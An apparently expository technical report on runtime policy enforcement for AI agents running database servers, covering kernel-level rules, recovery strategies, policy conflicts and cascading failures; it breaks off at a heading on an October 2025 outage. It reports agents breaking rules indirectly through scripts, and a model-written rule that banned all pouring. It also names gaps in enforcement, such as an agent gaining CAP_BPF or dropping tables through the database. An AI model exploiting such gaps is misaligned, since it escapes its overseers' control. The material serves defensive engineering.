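`unlink` is the kernel's operation for deleting a file. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, `notify` only sends the agent a message, and `kill` ends the process afterwards, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

ActPlane was tested with 38 rules on 190 short coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. A language model judged whether each session ended properly, meaning that the agent corrected a violation or that permitted work went ahead undisturbed. With ActPlane, 75.8% of sessions ended properly, compared with 45.3% to 48.9% for three methods that checked tool calls. Most of this difference came from sessions where the agent broke a rule indirectly, such as through a script. But ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

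Much of the benefit came from the explanation after `because`. Without explanations, the same system detected almost as many violations (75.4% instead of 77.2%), but agents complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% when explanations were included.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements.

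Kernel rules have two gaps that matter for db1. If the agent tells PostgreSQL to drop a table, the database deletes it, and ActPlane missed changes of this kind in a separate safety test. ActPlane's guarantees also don't cover an agent that gains `CAP_BPF`, the capability for loading eBPF programs. Root normally has that capability, which is another reason not to run the agent as root.

### Rules that need memory

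To apply a rule such as "delete a log only after a confirmed backup", software must either query the backup store at that moment or remember an earlier confirmation. Such rules are common. ActPlane reports 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 16% of the policies depended on earlier events, and 81% of the projects had at least one such policy.

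ActPlane can express them by adding a condition to a rule. In an example from a real project, it stops the agent from committing code `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.go"`. The tests must have passed after the last change to the source files, because an earlier pass did not test the current code.

LEANGUARD has three operators for this purpose. PREVIOUS refers to the last relevant event, ONCE to any earlier event, and SINCE to a condition that has held continuously from some event onwards. For Policy C, ONCE would accept any past confirmation. SINCE could also require that nobody has removed the backup copy since then, but only if the software detects removals. If a colleague empties the backup store by hand, the recorded confirmation is no longer correct, so the store still needs a final check.

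The rule must also link the two events to the same file. Otherwise, a confirmed backup of one log would allow the agent to delete another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) does this by comparing arguments, so an agent can read a file only after opening one with the same name. *Sapien* (2026) instead describes complete sequences of permitted calls. A call may run only if the call history, including that call, could still be the start of a permitted sequence.

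Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, keep track of where each argument came from. Adapted to db1, one of their origin rules and a permission would look like this:

```
origin archived_log { via: DeleteLog  argument: file
                      producer: ConfirmArchived }

log.delete(@target) { args: [file], quota: 1 }
```

The first rule requires the file name given to `DeleteLog` to be the stored result of a successful `ConfirmArchived` call. The agent cannot supply a name itself, even a correct one. `ConfirmArchived` must report an error when the backup is missing, because any successful call would satisfy the rule. In the second rule, `@target` is a slot that only a designated lookup can fill, and the quota allows one deletion. Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it after a failure, since a failed deletion may still have removed something.

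Quotas make policies harder to edit, because widening a permission can block a task that the policy used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete log 1 once and log 2 once, and the permission for log 2 comes first in the list. Someone then widens that first permission to cover both logs. If the agent deletes log 1 first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete log 2. It can, however, delete log 1 a second time, which the original policy forbade.

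Agenra checks for such losses. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the other 30.

### From single reactions to strategies

The simplest recovery language consists of event-condition-action rules, each of which specifies an action to take if a condition holds when an event occurs. AgentSpec uses rules of the same form, for example to make a self-driving car keep a greater distance from the vehicle ahead. In recovery, the event is usually a signal from the failing system, such as an alert about a full disk.

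These rules suit single reactions but do not cover what happens next. If the action fails, the same event may trigger it again. Rainbow, a framework for systems that repair themselves, addresses this with a language called Stitch. The framework predates language-model agents (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) and keeps repair logic outside the system it repairs, in explicit strategies that engineers can read and change.

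In Stitch, a tactic is a single repair step and a strategy is a tree of tactics. After each tactic, the choice of the next one depends on the observed effect, as Garlan (2014), in *Architecture Based Self Protection Composing and Reasoning about Denial of Service Mitigations*, explains. Each step can include a delay for the system to settle. For db1, a strategy in simplified Stitch notation might be:

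```
strategy RestoreArchiving [ diskAlmostFull && archiveFailing ] {
  t0: (archiveFailing) -> fixArchiveScript() wait 10 min {
    t1: (backlogShrinking)  -> done;
    t2: (!backlogShrinking) -> addDiskSpace() wait 2 min {
      t3: (!diskAlmostFull) -> done;
      t4: (diskAlmostFull)  -> callEngineer();
    }
  }
}
```

A tactic also declares its expected effect, which the software can compare with the result. In an example from the Rainbow Framework documentation, adding a server should reduce the number of unused servers by one. This is written `unusedServers' == unusedServers - 1`, where the apostrophe marks the new value.

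A tactic can achieve its own effect without solving the problem. The documentation describes a strategy that finishes after waiting 30 seconds for new replicas to appear, which it calls "probably not what would be intended". It recommends finishing only when the original shortage is gone. Installing a new script on db1 is not enough, so the strategy above checks whether the backlog is shrinking.

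When several strategies apply, Rainbow chooses the one with the highest expected utility. According to slides by Garlan (2016), engineers estimate how each tactic affects qualities such as speed or cost, how likely each outcome is, and how much each quality matters.

For example, suppose an owner gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping the logs and 0.4 to keeping the database online. Repairing the archive has an 80% chance of achieving both. If the repair fails, the disk fills and the database stops, but the logs survive. The expected utility of the repair is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Deleting the logs keeps the database online, but the backups can no longer be used to restore it to its current state, so the expected utility is 0.4.

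If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, repair scores 0.82 and deletion scores 0.9, so Rainbow would choose deletion. Whatever the weights, an owner who would never accept that loss should forbid deletion with a permission rule such as Policy C.

### The escalation ladder

An agent that improvises recovery may retry forever or abandon a good plan after a brief network fault. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, examined 70 open-source agent projects. In 42, the model chose each step in a simple loop, and such loops commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts.

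Wei proposes a ladder with three steps:

1. **Retry** the failed step unchanged, for example after a timeout.
2. **Repair** it locally by changing its settings, while the rest of the plan stays the same.
3. **Replan** the whole task.

The agent must exhaust one recovery step before moving to the next. Software enforces this by recording a status for each failed action, which starts as "pristine" and changes to "retried" and then "patched". It rejects a repair until the action has been retried, and a new plan until a repair has been attempted for every failed action.

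Each action also has a time limit and a maximum number of retries. With a limit of two minutes and three retries, an action can run for at most 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 minutes. The maximum times for all actions, plus any time limits for human replies, add up to an upper bound on how long the whole plan can take. This bound covers only one plan, so an owner also needs to limit the number of new plans.

Wei has not built or tested the design, and its strict order has an obvious drawback. PostgreSQL has been retrying the archive job on db1 for nine days without success, because a retry cannot correct an outdated address. Under a rule against skipping steps, the agent would still have to retry once more. Retrying a step that may have partly succeeded, such as a failover, could also do harm. Wei recommends fewer retries for actions with lasting effects.

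### Recovery budgets

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) match the first recovery action to the type of failure and prefer small repairs to a new plan. A timeout leads to a retry after a pause, a malformed argument to a correction, and outdated information to a fresh lookup.

The system also has a recovery budget that limits retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to a stronger model, time and cost. Every attempt uses part of the budget, even if it fails. When the budget runs out, the system must stop, accept a reduced result or call a person.

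The main experiment used 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and deliberately introduced faults. In one part, Babu and Agrawal gave three methods the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched to the failure | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Replan from the start | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
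| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Choosing the right recovery action mattered most when the agent had few attempts. This is a reason to doubt a strict ladder, under which an agent with a single attempt could only retry. The advantage of choosing well nearly disappeared with five attempts, but trying to restart a live database five times would be far more disruptive than running five simulated lookups.

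The matched method did worst on the faults most like an outage, completing 79.3% of tasks when a tool timed out and 75.3% when a tool was unavailable. It completed 100% of tasks when information was outdated or contradictory, probably in part because the same team designed both the faults and the responses.

Checking the result after a repair also helped. When tools returned plausible but wrong answers, methods without this check passed on the error in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases, while no errors got through with it. On db1, an equivalent error would be an archive script that reports success without copying anything.

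A smaller trial with a live language model could not show which method worked best, because all three completed all 30 of their runs. Neither experiment included irreversible actions, for which Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter checks and possibly human confirmation.

### Policies A, B and C in one notation

The three policies for db1 and db2 fit a simple notation with a few keywords:

```
A  WHEN    the live database is silent for 30 seconds
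   DO      switch to the other server; shut the old one out

B  WHEN    disk use passes 95%
   DO      delete files older than 7 days; restart the database

C  FORBID  deleting a log file
   UNLESS  the archive holds that file
```

Written this way, the policies are easy to read, and the gaps in them are easier to find.

| Policy | How long to wait | How often to repeat | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
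| A | 30 seconds before the switch, but no limit on the switch itself | No limit on switching back if db2 also falls silent | No instruction if the old server cannot be shut out |
| B | No delay before measuring the disk again | No limit, even if the disk stays above 95% | No next step if deletion frees too little space |
| C | No maximum age for a confirmation | No limit on repeated requests after a refusal | No instruction for when the disk fills |

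Policy C may not need all of these details, since its only job is to refuse. But some other rule has to deal with the full disk. A more complete version of Policy B could be:

```
B  WHEN    disk use stays above 95% for 5 minutes
   STEP 1  delete temporary files older than 7 days; wait 2 minutes
   STEP 2  if the archive job is failing, propose a repair;
           after installation, wait 10 minutes
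   STEP 3  call the engineer on duty
   LIMIT   each step once in 6 hours
   STOP    when disk use is below 90%
```

The times are illustrative. This version no longer restarts the database automatically. A restart helps only if the database still has deleted files open. The software should store the LIMIT count outside the agent so that restarting the agent doesn't reset the count. The new wording also removes the conflict with Policy C, which could be resolved in the original version only by a combining rule.

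### Who writes the rules

The people responsible for a system should set its safety limits, such as Policy C, but they often leave out details that software needs. In the ActPlane survey, 73.6% of the policies that software could check relied on knowledge of the project or the current task. "Run the tests", for example, does not specify which command runs them. An agent that has read the project's files can often supply the missing command, so it makes sense to let a model draft the rule.

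Models can now write valid rules cheaply. GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies into ActPlane's language in 34 minutes, for about three cents each. All compiled, and only two needed a second attempt.

Valid rules can still have the wrong scope. In the test with 190 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ActPlane rules, and most of the missed violations came from rules that were too narrow. After the model was given evidence of the misses and revised its rules once, the detection rate rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. The higher figure is probably optimistic because the team tested the revised rules on the same sessions.

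In another test, GPT-5.5 used only the task descriptions to write a policy for each of 361 office and system tasks. The policies stopped the harm in 78 of the 106 tasks that were unsafe without them. They were also triggered in 16% of the tasks that were already safe.

In earlier tests, OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87.26% of risky code in examples it had not seen. The rules missed some risky code because they protected only the configuration files named in o1's examples and not similar files beside them. For a household robot, o1 turned a warning about spilling liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the ActPlane results still include both rules that are too narrow and rules that are too broad.

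There is much less evidence on recovery strategies. The closest case is again from AgentSpec, where rules that o1 wrote for a self-driving car prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. o1's rule against collisions stopped the car abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the car's speed and distance. None of these studies had a model choose waiting times or retry limits for a live server.

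A model's draft therefore needs testing on past incidents and routine work before an engineer approves it. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their rules, then corrected them by hand and kept them fixed during the experiment. ActPlane lets an agent add rules while it works, but only ones that restrict it further. On db1, the agent could add a rule protecting another directory but could not remove Policy C or create an exception to it.

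## Conflicts between policies and how they are resolved

The rewritten Policy B no longer conflicts with Policy C, but someone had to notice the conflict first, which is harder when several teams write rules for the same servers. Lupu and Sloman (1997) argued in *Conflict analysis for management policies* that preventing overlaps between policies is neither possible nor desirable, and that some overlaps cause no conflict. The examples below use the original Policy B, which deletes old files of every kind and restarts the database.

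### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example on db1 and db2 |
|---|---|
| One rule permits what another forbids | A housekeeping rule lets the agent delete any file older than seven days, but Policy C protects the unarchived logs among them |
| One rule requires what another forbids | Policy B orders the deletion that Policy C forbids |
| Two required actions undo each other | Policy A shuts db1 out after a switch, but db1's disk is still full, so Policy B starts the database there again |
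| Two safe actions are unsafe together | One agent restarts db1 while another restarts db2, so neither server is available |

*A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002) summarises the classification of policy conflicts that Lupu and Sloman first published in 1999. "Modality conflicts" arise from the form of the rules, when one rule permits or requires an action that another forbids. "Application specific" conflicts arise from the constraints of a particular system.

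Software can detect a possible modality conflict without understanding the rules. According to the Imperial College slide *Modality Conflicts*, it only has to find two rules that overlap in who acts, on what, and with which action. One combination on the slide looks like a conflict but is harmless. An agent that is permitted to restart the database but required not to can obey both rules by not restarting it.

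A missing permission can cause the same conflict as a prohibition. Many policy systems refuse whatever no rule permits, so they would refuse Policy B's database restart if no rule permitted restarts. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) links such conflicts to the lack of a clear relationship between permissions and obligations in AOPL, a policy language that Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008.

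Comparing the wording of rules does not reveal that restarting both servers at once is dangerous, because the two commands name different servers. Someone who knows the system has to declare it. In the notation of Chomicki, Lobo and Naqvi (2003), in *Conflict Resolution Using Logic Programming*, the declaration would be:

```
never restart(db1) ∧ restart(db2)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". A monitor, a program between the policies and the system, cancels requested actions until the remaining actions satisfy every such declaration. It should cancel as few as possible, and the owner can specify which action has priority.

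### Combining rules

Five rules for combining verdicts are common:

- **Deny overrides:** a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions.
- **Permit overrides:** a single permission outweighs any number of refusals.
- **First applicable:** the first matching rule in the list decides.
- **Explicit priority:** the matching rule with the highest number decides.
- **Most specific wins:** the rule with the narrowest scope decides.

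XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, resolves policy conflicts with algorithms such as deny overrides, permit overrides, first applicable and only-one-applicable, which returns "Indeterminate" if more than one policy applies. The standard algorithms listed by ITU (2013), the United Nations telecommunications agency, don't include explicit priority or specificity, but XACML lets users define their own algorithms.

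Suppose db1 has these four rules, in this order:

1. Housekeeping: the agent may delete files older than seven days (priority 100).
2. Policy C: nobody may delete a log file that the archive does not hold (priority 10).
3. Change freeze: nobody may install scripts on db1 this week (priority 50).
4. Archive repair: the agent may install an archive script on db1 that an engineer has approved (priority 60).

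The system should refuse the agent's request to delete an eight-day-old log that has no other copy, but allow its request to install the corrected archive script, which an engineer has approved.

| Combining rule | Delete the unarchived log | Install the corrected script |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Deny | Deny (wrong) |
| Permit overrides | Allow (wrong) | Allow |
| First applicable | Allow (wrong) | Deny (wrong) |
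| Explicit priority | Allow (wrong) | Allow |
| Most specific wins | No verdict | Allow |

The deny-overrides rule blocks the repair because it gives the general freeze priority over a permission written for exactly this case. The permit-overrides rule is more dangerous because any team that can add a permission can cancel Policy C without mentioning it. The first-applicable rule gives the wrong result for both requests, but it would give the right result for both if someone reversed the list.

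Explicit priority fails because the teams chose their numbers separately, the housekeeping team on a scale up to 100 and the backup team on a scale up to 10. Damianou and colleagues warn that priorities can easily lead to inconsistent behaviour when several people assign them. Preferring the more specific rule does not resolve the conflict over the log, because neither rule is narrower than the other. The housekeeping rule covers old files of every kind, while Policy C covers unarchived logs of every age.

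Applying several combining rules in sequence does not necessarily help. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) compares priority first. Among rules of equal priority, "deny" outranks "approve", which outranks "allow". Specificity and then version break any remaining ties. On db1, this method would delete the log, because the housekeeping rule's priority of 100 is higher than Policy C's 10, so the preference for "deny" never applies. Specificity and version cannot change the verdict, since the rules they compare all have the same one.

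AOPL handles both requests correctly, but it requires more work from the people who write the rules. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that a strict rule in AOPL has no exceptions, a defeasible rule may have some, and `prefer(d1, d2)` ranks one defeasible rule above another. The owner of db1 could make Policy C strict and rank the archive repair above the change freeze, but rule writers need such a preference for every pair of defeasible rules that can conflict. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) favours explicit rules about rules, because a rule's position in a list and its priority number have no meaning of their own.

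### The deadlock between Policies B and C

Deny overrides is a sound default for permissions. Damianou and colleagues explain that it rests on the assumption that preventing an action does less harm than performing it. This is usually true of a request to read a file, because a refusal leaves the system unchanged.

A failing system keeps getting worse after a refusal. On db1, Policy B orders the deletion of old logs, Policy C forbids it, and deny overrides sides with Policy C. This is the right verdict on the deletion, since an outage does less harm than the loss of a log's only copy. But the disk continues to fill, and the other remedies may also be blocked:

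- The change freeze forbids installing the corrected archive script.
- No rule permits adding disk space, so the system refuses by default.
- Policy A switches to db2 only after 30 seconds of silence, and db1 is still responding.

Each refusal has a reasonable purpose, but together they lead to an outage. *Monitors for History-Based Policies* (Chomicki and Lobo, 2001) points out that a monitor that cancels every action satisfies every constraint. A log without violations is therefore poor evidence that a set of recovery rules works. Telling the monitor to cancel as little as possible does not help here, because the constraints rule out every remedy.

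If a monitor cancels only the deletion, the restart in Policy B still goes ahead, and the database goes offline briefly without gaining any space. Chomicki and colleagues describe a similar case in which a shop cancels the shipment of a defective product but still charges the customer. Their solution is a monitor that ignores the triggering event, which cancels everything the event would have caused. On db1, that would mean ignoring the disk alert, which would also stop any rule that calls an engineer when the disk is nearly full. A simpler solution is to run the restart only if the deletion succeeds.

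Chomicki and Lobo also describe monitors that delay an action until it no longer causes a conflict. Such a monitor would delay the deletion until the old logs were archived, but PostgreSQL would then remove them itself.

### Ways out of the deadlock

The owner could provide a fallback action that the policies never refuse. Wu and colleagues describe an older version of this idea from safety-critical control systems, in which a monitor transfers control to a trusted, often simpler controller when the system can no longer meet its safety condition. They add that designers must specify separately what a safe mode may do and when it starts.

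On db1, the fallback could be a large reserve file of useless data that the agent is allowed to delete in an emergency. If the last 3% of the disk will fill in about five hours, deleting a reserve file of the same size gives roughly five more. This requires neither a working archive nor help from another team. But it works only once, and the file would be deleted under Policy B as an old file unless the owner exempted it. Stopping the database early would be a worse fallback, because its silence would trigger Policy A.

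Ranking goals helps an agent choose among several possible actions. Suppose the owner ranks keeping all data recoverable first, keeping the database online second and saving money third. The agent compares actions on the first goal and considers the next only if they tie. Deletion fails on the first goal, waiting fails on the second, and adding disk space fails only on the third, so the agent adds disk space. The weakness of a strict ranking is that no benefit to a lower goal can outweigh any loss on a higher one, so the agent would accept a day offline to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to a single log. The owner can soften this by treating all risks below a stated limit as equal.

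A utility function permits such trade-offs, but its results depend on uncertain estimates. In the earlier example with Rainbow, the owner divided a total weight of 1 between keeping the logs and keeping the database online. If w is the weight on the logs and p is the chance that the archive repair works, repair scores p + (1 − p)w and deletion scores 1 − w. Repair has the higher score when:

w > (1 − p) / (2 − p)

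The agent chooses repair over deletion if the logs' weight is above 0.17 when p is 80%, or above 0.33 when p is 50%. If the owner sets the weight at 0.25, the agent would therefore repair at 80% and delete at 50%, although the owner's priorities had not changed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) avoids this by applying hard policy constraints, such as Policy C, before ranking options by utility. The agent needs a fallback in case the constraints exclude every option.

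The agent can also call a person, but the request needs a deadline based on how soon the failure will happen. If the disk will fill in five hours and adding space takes 30 minutes, an answer after four and a half hours is too late. The agent could call one engineer immediately and another after an hour, then delete the reserve file if neither has answered after four hours. It would still treat silence as a refusal of anything risky, but it could free some space before the disk filled.

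An engineer's approval may not be enough to override Policy C. Under *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), approval cannot override a separate requirement that the action violates. If db1 had such a rule, an engineer could approve more disk space but not the deletion of an unarchived log. Someone with authority over Policy C would have to change the policy to allow that deletion.

### Rules that lower levels cannot loosen

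Layered authority settles in advance whose rules take precedence. The owner writes the top layer, and teams or agents below may add restrictions but may not remove any. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar principle in its design for an agent operating system, which refuses by default and permits only what all the relevant policies allow.

Wu and colleagues give a formal version with a root policy K and an operational policy P. An action may run only if both policies permit it and the evidence satisfies every requirement in either policy. Let Allow(K, P) be the set of actions that may run for a given request, evidence, context and time, and let ∅ be an empty operational policy. Then:

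Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Adding an operational policy can therefore remove permitted actions but cannot add any, a property Wu and colleagues call root-policy dominance. It holds because every action in the first set has passed the tests of both K and P, and when P is empty only the tests of K remain.

If Policy C is in the root policy of db1, a team could add a rule that allows deletions only at night, but not one that allows the deletion of unarchived logs.

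The result holds only if P cannot change K's permissions, K's evidence requirements or how the system interprets that evidence. For example, Policy C requires evidence that the archive holds a file. If a team could redefine this evidence as a success message from the archive job, the text of Policy C would stay the same, but a faulty script that reported success without copying anything would allow unarchived logs to be deleted.

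Adding a rule can only narrow what the agent may do, as long as both the old rules and the new one must permit each action. Replacing, deleting or reordering rules can widen it. Wu and colleagues cite Progent, a permission system that uses a solver to classify proposed changes. Progent can accept a narrower policy automatically but requires separate approval for a wider one.

Root-policy dominance limits what the agent may run but does not guarantee that it can still do anything useful. The root policy may be wrong, and every lower layer can add another refusal. A team could forbid the agent to delete the reserve file. The owner therefore also needs a guarantee that no lower rule can block the fallback when db1 needs it. This guarantee is an exception to the principle that lower layers may always add restrictions, so the owner should limit it to one well-tested action.

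### Finding conflicts before deployment

Engineers can search for conflicts with a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. For two rules, the formula describes a situation in which both apply and give opposite verdicts on the same action. For Policies B and C, it is:

```
disk_use > 95  ∧  age(file) > 7 days
               ∧  is_log(file)  ∧  ¬archived(file)
```

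The symbol ¬ means "not". The solver might return a disk at 96% and an eight-day-old log that is not in the archive, which engineers can use as a test case. If it proves that no such situation exists, the two rules cannot conflict in this way, as long as the formula describes the system correctly.

A solver uses only the facts in the formula. The rewritten Policy B deletes only temporary files in its first step, so it should not conflict with Policy C. But the solver could still return a file that is both temporary and a database log, unless an engineer adds the fact that no such file exists.

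Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, used a solver to look for conflicting rules in six public system prompts, the standing instructions that govern an AI product. They extracted 276 rules, split them into 560 clauses and compared 30,944 pairs of clauses from different rules. They found 170 pairs of rules that could conflict. In one example, a coding agent must rewrite inefficient code but must not change any code if the requested feature already exists.

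The team then created 1,402 concrete situations from these pairs and tested how models responded. In 13,335 trials where both rules applied and a judging model could assess the result, the models behaved as follows:

| Outcome | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Obeyed both rules | 35.4% |
| Obeyed only the earlier rule in the prompt | 17.7% |
| Obeyed only the later rule | 24.4% |
| Obeyed neither | 22.5% |

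The models showed no consistent preference for earlier or later rules. With the Gemini Diffusion prompt, they followed only the earlier rule in 45.8% of all trials and only the later rule in 5.3%. With the ChatGPT prompt, they followed only the earlier rule in 9.3% and only the later rule in 41.7%. The study did not test the same rules without a conflict, so some violations may have other causes. The tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the results are a good reason to put the combining rule in separate software instead of relying on the model to reconcile its instructions.

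Comparing rules in pairs can miss a deadlock in which a different rule blocks each remedy. To find one, engineers can list the possible remedies and use the solver to search for a situation in which the disk is filling and the policies block every remedy. On db1, the solver would find the combination of a failing archive, a change freeze and no permission to add disk space.

### Conflicts that appear only at run time

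Damianou and colleagues distinguish static conflicts, which are visible in the text of the rules, from dynamic ones, which arise only in certain states of the system. The conflict over unarchived logs is dynamic, because it disappears when the archive works. A solver can still find it, since the formula includes the archive's status, but it cannot find a conflict that depends on something missing from the formula. For example, the database in the ClusterLabs thread needed more than 60 seconds to stop. If a restart under Policy B took that long on db1, Policy A would start a switch to db2 in the middle of it. The solver would detect this only if the formula included the length of a restart.

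A monitor can also miss a conflict because of timing. The monitors that Chomicki and colleagues describe treat all events within a chosen period as simultaneous. With one-minute periods, a restart of db1 at 14:00:59 and a restart of db2 at 14:01:01 fall into different periods, so the rule against restarting both together does not stop them. Chomicki and Lobo later added constraints that refer to earlier periods, which could forbid restarting one server in the minute after the other. Another solution is a lock that only one agent can hold at a time.

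Sources of evidence can conflict too. For example, the archive job on db1 may report that it copied a log that is missing from the backup store. *Cognitive Admission Control* lets a policy rank its sources, and reports a conflict if two sources of equal rank disagree. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, conflicting evidence does not satisfy a requirement, so the agent could not delete the log. The owner of db1 should rank the backup store's list of files above the archive job's report.

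## How one recovery action sets off another

A slow restart of db1 under Policy B can set off Policy A's switch to db2, which is a small cascade. A recovery action can also create load that triggers further failures and repairs. Most evidence about cascades comes from ordinary automation, which restarted services and moved databases long before language models existed. AI agents that administer the same kinds of system can start the same cascades.

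### Retries after a restart

While a service restarts, the programs that call it get no response, and many send their requests again. Thousands of these retries can overwhelm a server that has just come back and still has a queue to clear.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The team raised the arrival rate to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returned it to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. With about 100 requests waiting, a new one takes roughly ten seconds to reach the front. By then its sender has given up and sent another copy, so the server is processing a request that nobody is waiting for. When the team limited new requests to 8 per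 second, the server recovered quickly.

A restart can have the same effect as the spike. At 9.5 requests per second, a server that is down for 15 seconds could return to about 140 waiting requests.

Retries also multiply when services call one another in layers. If each of five layers makes three attempts, one user's request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests at the bottom, according to Nextpoint's summary of the Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. Amazon therefore recommends retrying at only one layer.

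### Failover to a server that is not ready

A failover moves the whole load to another machine at once. A busy database keeps frequently used data in memory, but a spare server that has answered few queries has to fetch most of it from disk, which is much slower.

One automatic failover set off another at GitHub on 10 September 2012. According to GitHub (2012), a change to the structure of its main database raised the load so much that a health check failed. The failover software moved the live role to a second server, which had little of the data in memory. That server slowed down under the site's normal traffic and failed its own health check, so the software moved the role back. An administrator stopped the switching by turning on maintenance mode, which disables health checks and automatic failover.

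The remedy, maintenance mode, caused the next day's trouble. It had also prevented the standby server from following the new live one, so the standby returned incorrect results. When the team turned maintenance mode off, the cluster software crashed, and the three servers split into two groups that no longer coordinated. One group stopped its database. The other made an outdated server live for seven minutes, during which unauthorized people could access 16 private repositories.

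Matsunobu, who wrote a failover tool for the MySQL database, responded to the outage in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care* (2012) with the advice "Do not repeat failover". Matsunobu knew of other cases in which an overloaded server stopped accepting connections and each replacement failed under the same load.

### Health checks that remove working servers

Most health checks test whether a server answers in time, so a server that is briefly busy can fail in the same way as a dead one. GitHub's *Today's Downtime* describes an incident in which an administrator marked a faulty disk as failed so that it could be replaced. The command was correct and aimed at the right machine, but it briefly froze the active database server just as the failover system was checking it, and the failover system powered the server down.

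Removing a slow server shifts its work to the others, which may then slow down too. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes such a case at a large commercial gaming platform. Each active server had to send regular messages to a cluster manager. If a server missed its deadline, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Servers went to sleep quickly but took longer to wake.

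After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became too busy to send their messages on time, so the manager put them into sleep mode as well. The replacements came online with too few servers to share the load, and soon sent their messages late too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

### Servers that shut each other down

With only two servers, shutting the old one out, as Policy A does, can start a loop of reboots. If the connection between them breaks, each may treat the other as dead. According to Alteeve's *The 2-Node Myth*, one server then forces the other to reboot, and the rebooted server, unable to reach its partner, forces the partner to reboot. This repeats until the connection returns. Ehlert (2013), in *Two-node cluster*, reported this kind of loop after disabling one server's network interface as a test. It ended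 only when Ehlert powered off a server by hand.

A short network fault can make many pairs of servers shut each other down at once. *Downtime last Saturday* (imbriaco, 2012) describes this happening at GitHub, which kept its files on pairs of servers. In December 2012, GitHub's internal network froze for about a minute and a half, and many standby servers sent commands to shut down their partners so that they could take over. Some of these commands did not get through. When the network recovered, both servers in a number of pairs were due to be active, and they shut each other down. Staff had to work out which server in each pair held the latest data before starting it, and recovery took more than five hours.

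### Controllers that undo each other's work

Two programs can also work against each other without exchanging messages. In a case that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, an air-conditioning failure caused a server's processor to overheat, and a temperature controller put the server to sleep. The load balancer, which distributes work among servers, treated the server as idle and sent it more work, so the processor overheated again.

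Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the underlying defect a metastable fault. Each component would restore stability if it worked alone, but its corrections disturb another component, whose corrections then disturb the first. Such a fault is hard to find by inspecting one program at a time. In this case the two components affected each other through temperature, which designers of load balancers rarely consider.

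### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a system stays in a bad state after the event that caused it has ended. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and added one case from inside Twitter. They found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of 15 major AWS outages over ten years. The longest lasted more than three days.

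Engineers' errors and hidden bugs made up about 45% of the triggers. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and engineers reduced the load to recover from more than half. Many reports gave few details, so the team often had to judge whether a failure was metastable. The collection consists mostly of outages serious enough to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how common these failures are.

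In an experiment from the same study, three servers ran the database MongoDB under a steady load of about 6,200 requests per second. Clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The database recovered when the team cut the main server's processing power by 80% for nine seconds, but when the cut lasted ten seconds, it did not recover during the 500-second run. Clients were then sending about 20,000 requests per second, of which only about 600 succeeded.

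A system is safe from such failures if its normal load is low enough:

safe load < normal capacity / greatest amplification

If each request can cause up to two retries, the work can triple, so the load must stay below a third of capacity to rule out a lasting overload. Few owners would pay for that many idle servers, so most systems run at loads where a large enough disruption could leave them overloaded even after it ends.

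Fixing the original fault may not end the failure. In the Twitter case, engineers reduced the load to its pre-incident level, but requests kept failing until the engineers restarted the service. The backlog had filled the service's memory, and clearing memory used processing time the service needed to work through the backlog. A restart can end a cascade or start one, depending on what is keeping the system overloaded.

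Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that Huang's team treats every metastable failure as an overload. The gaming platform's main symptom was a changing number of servers, which someone looking for overload might miss. They also argue that reducing load treats a symptom. In their analysis of retries, a server can avoid the failure without turning users away if it handles original requests before retries.

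### The AWS outage of October 2025

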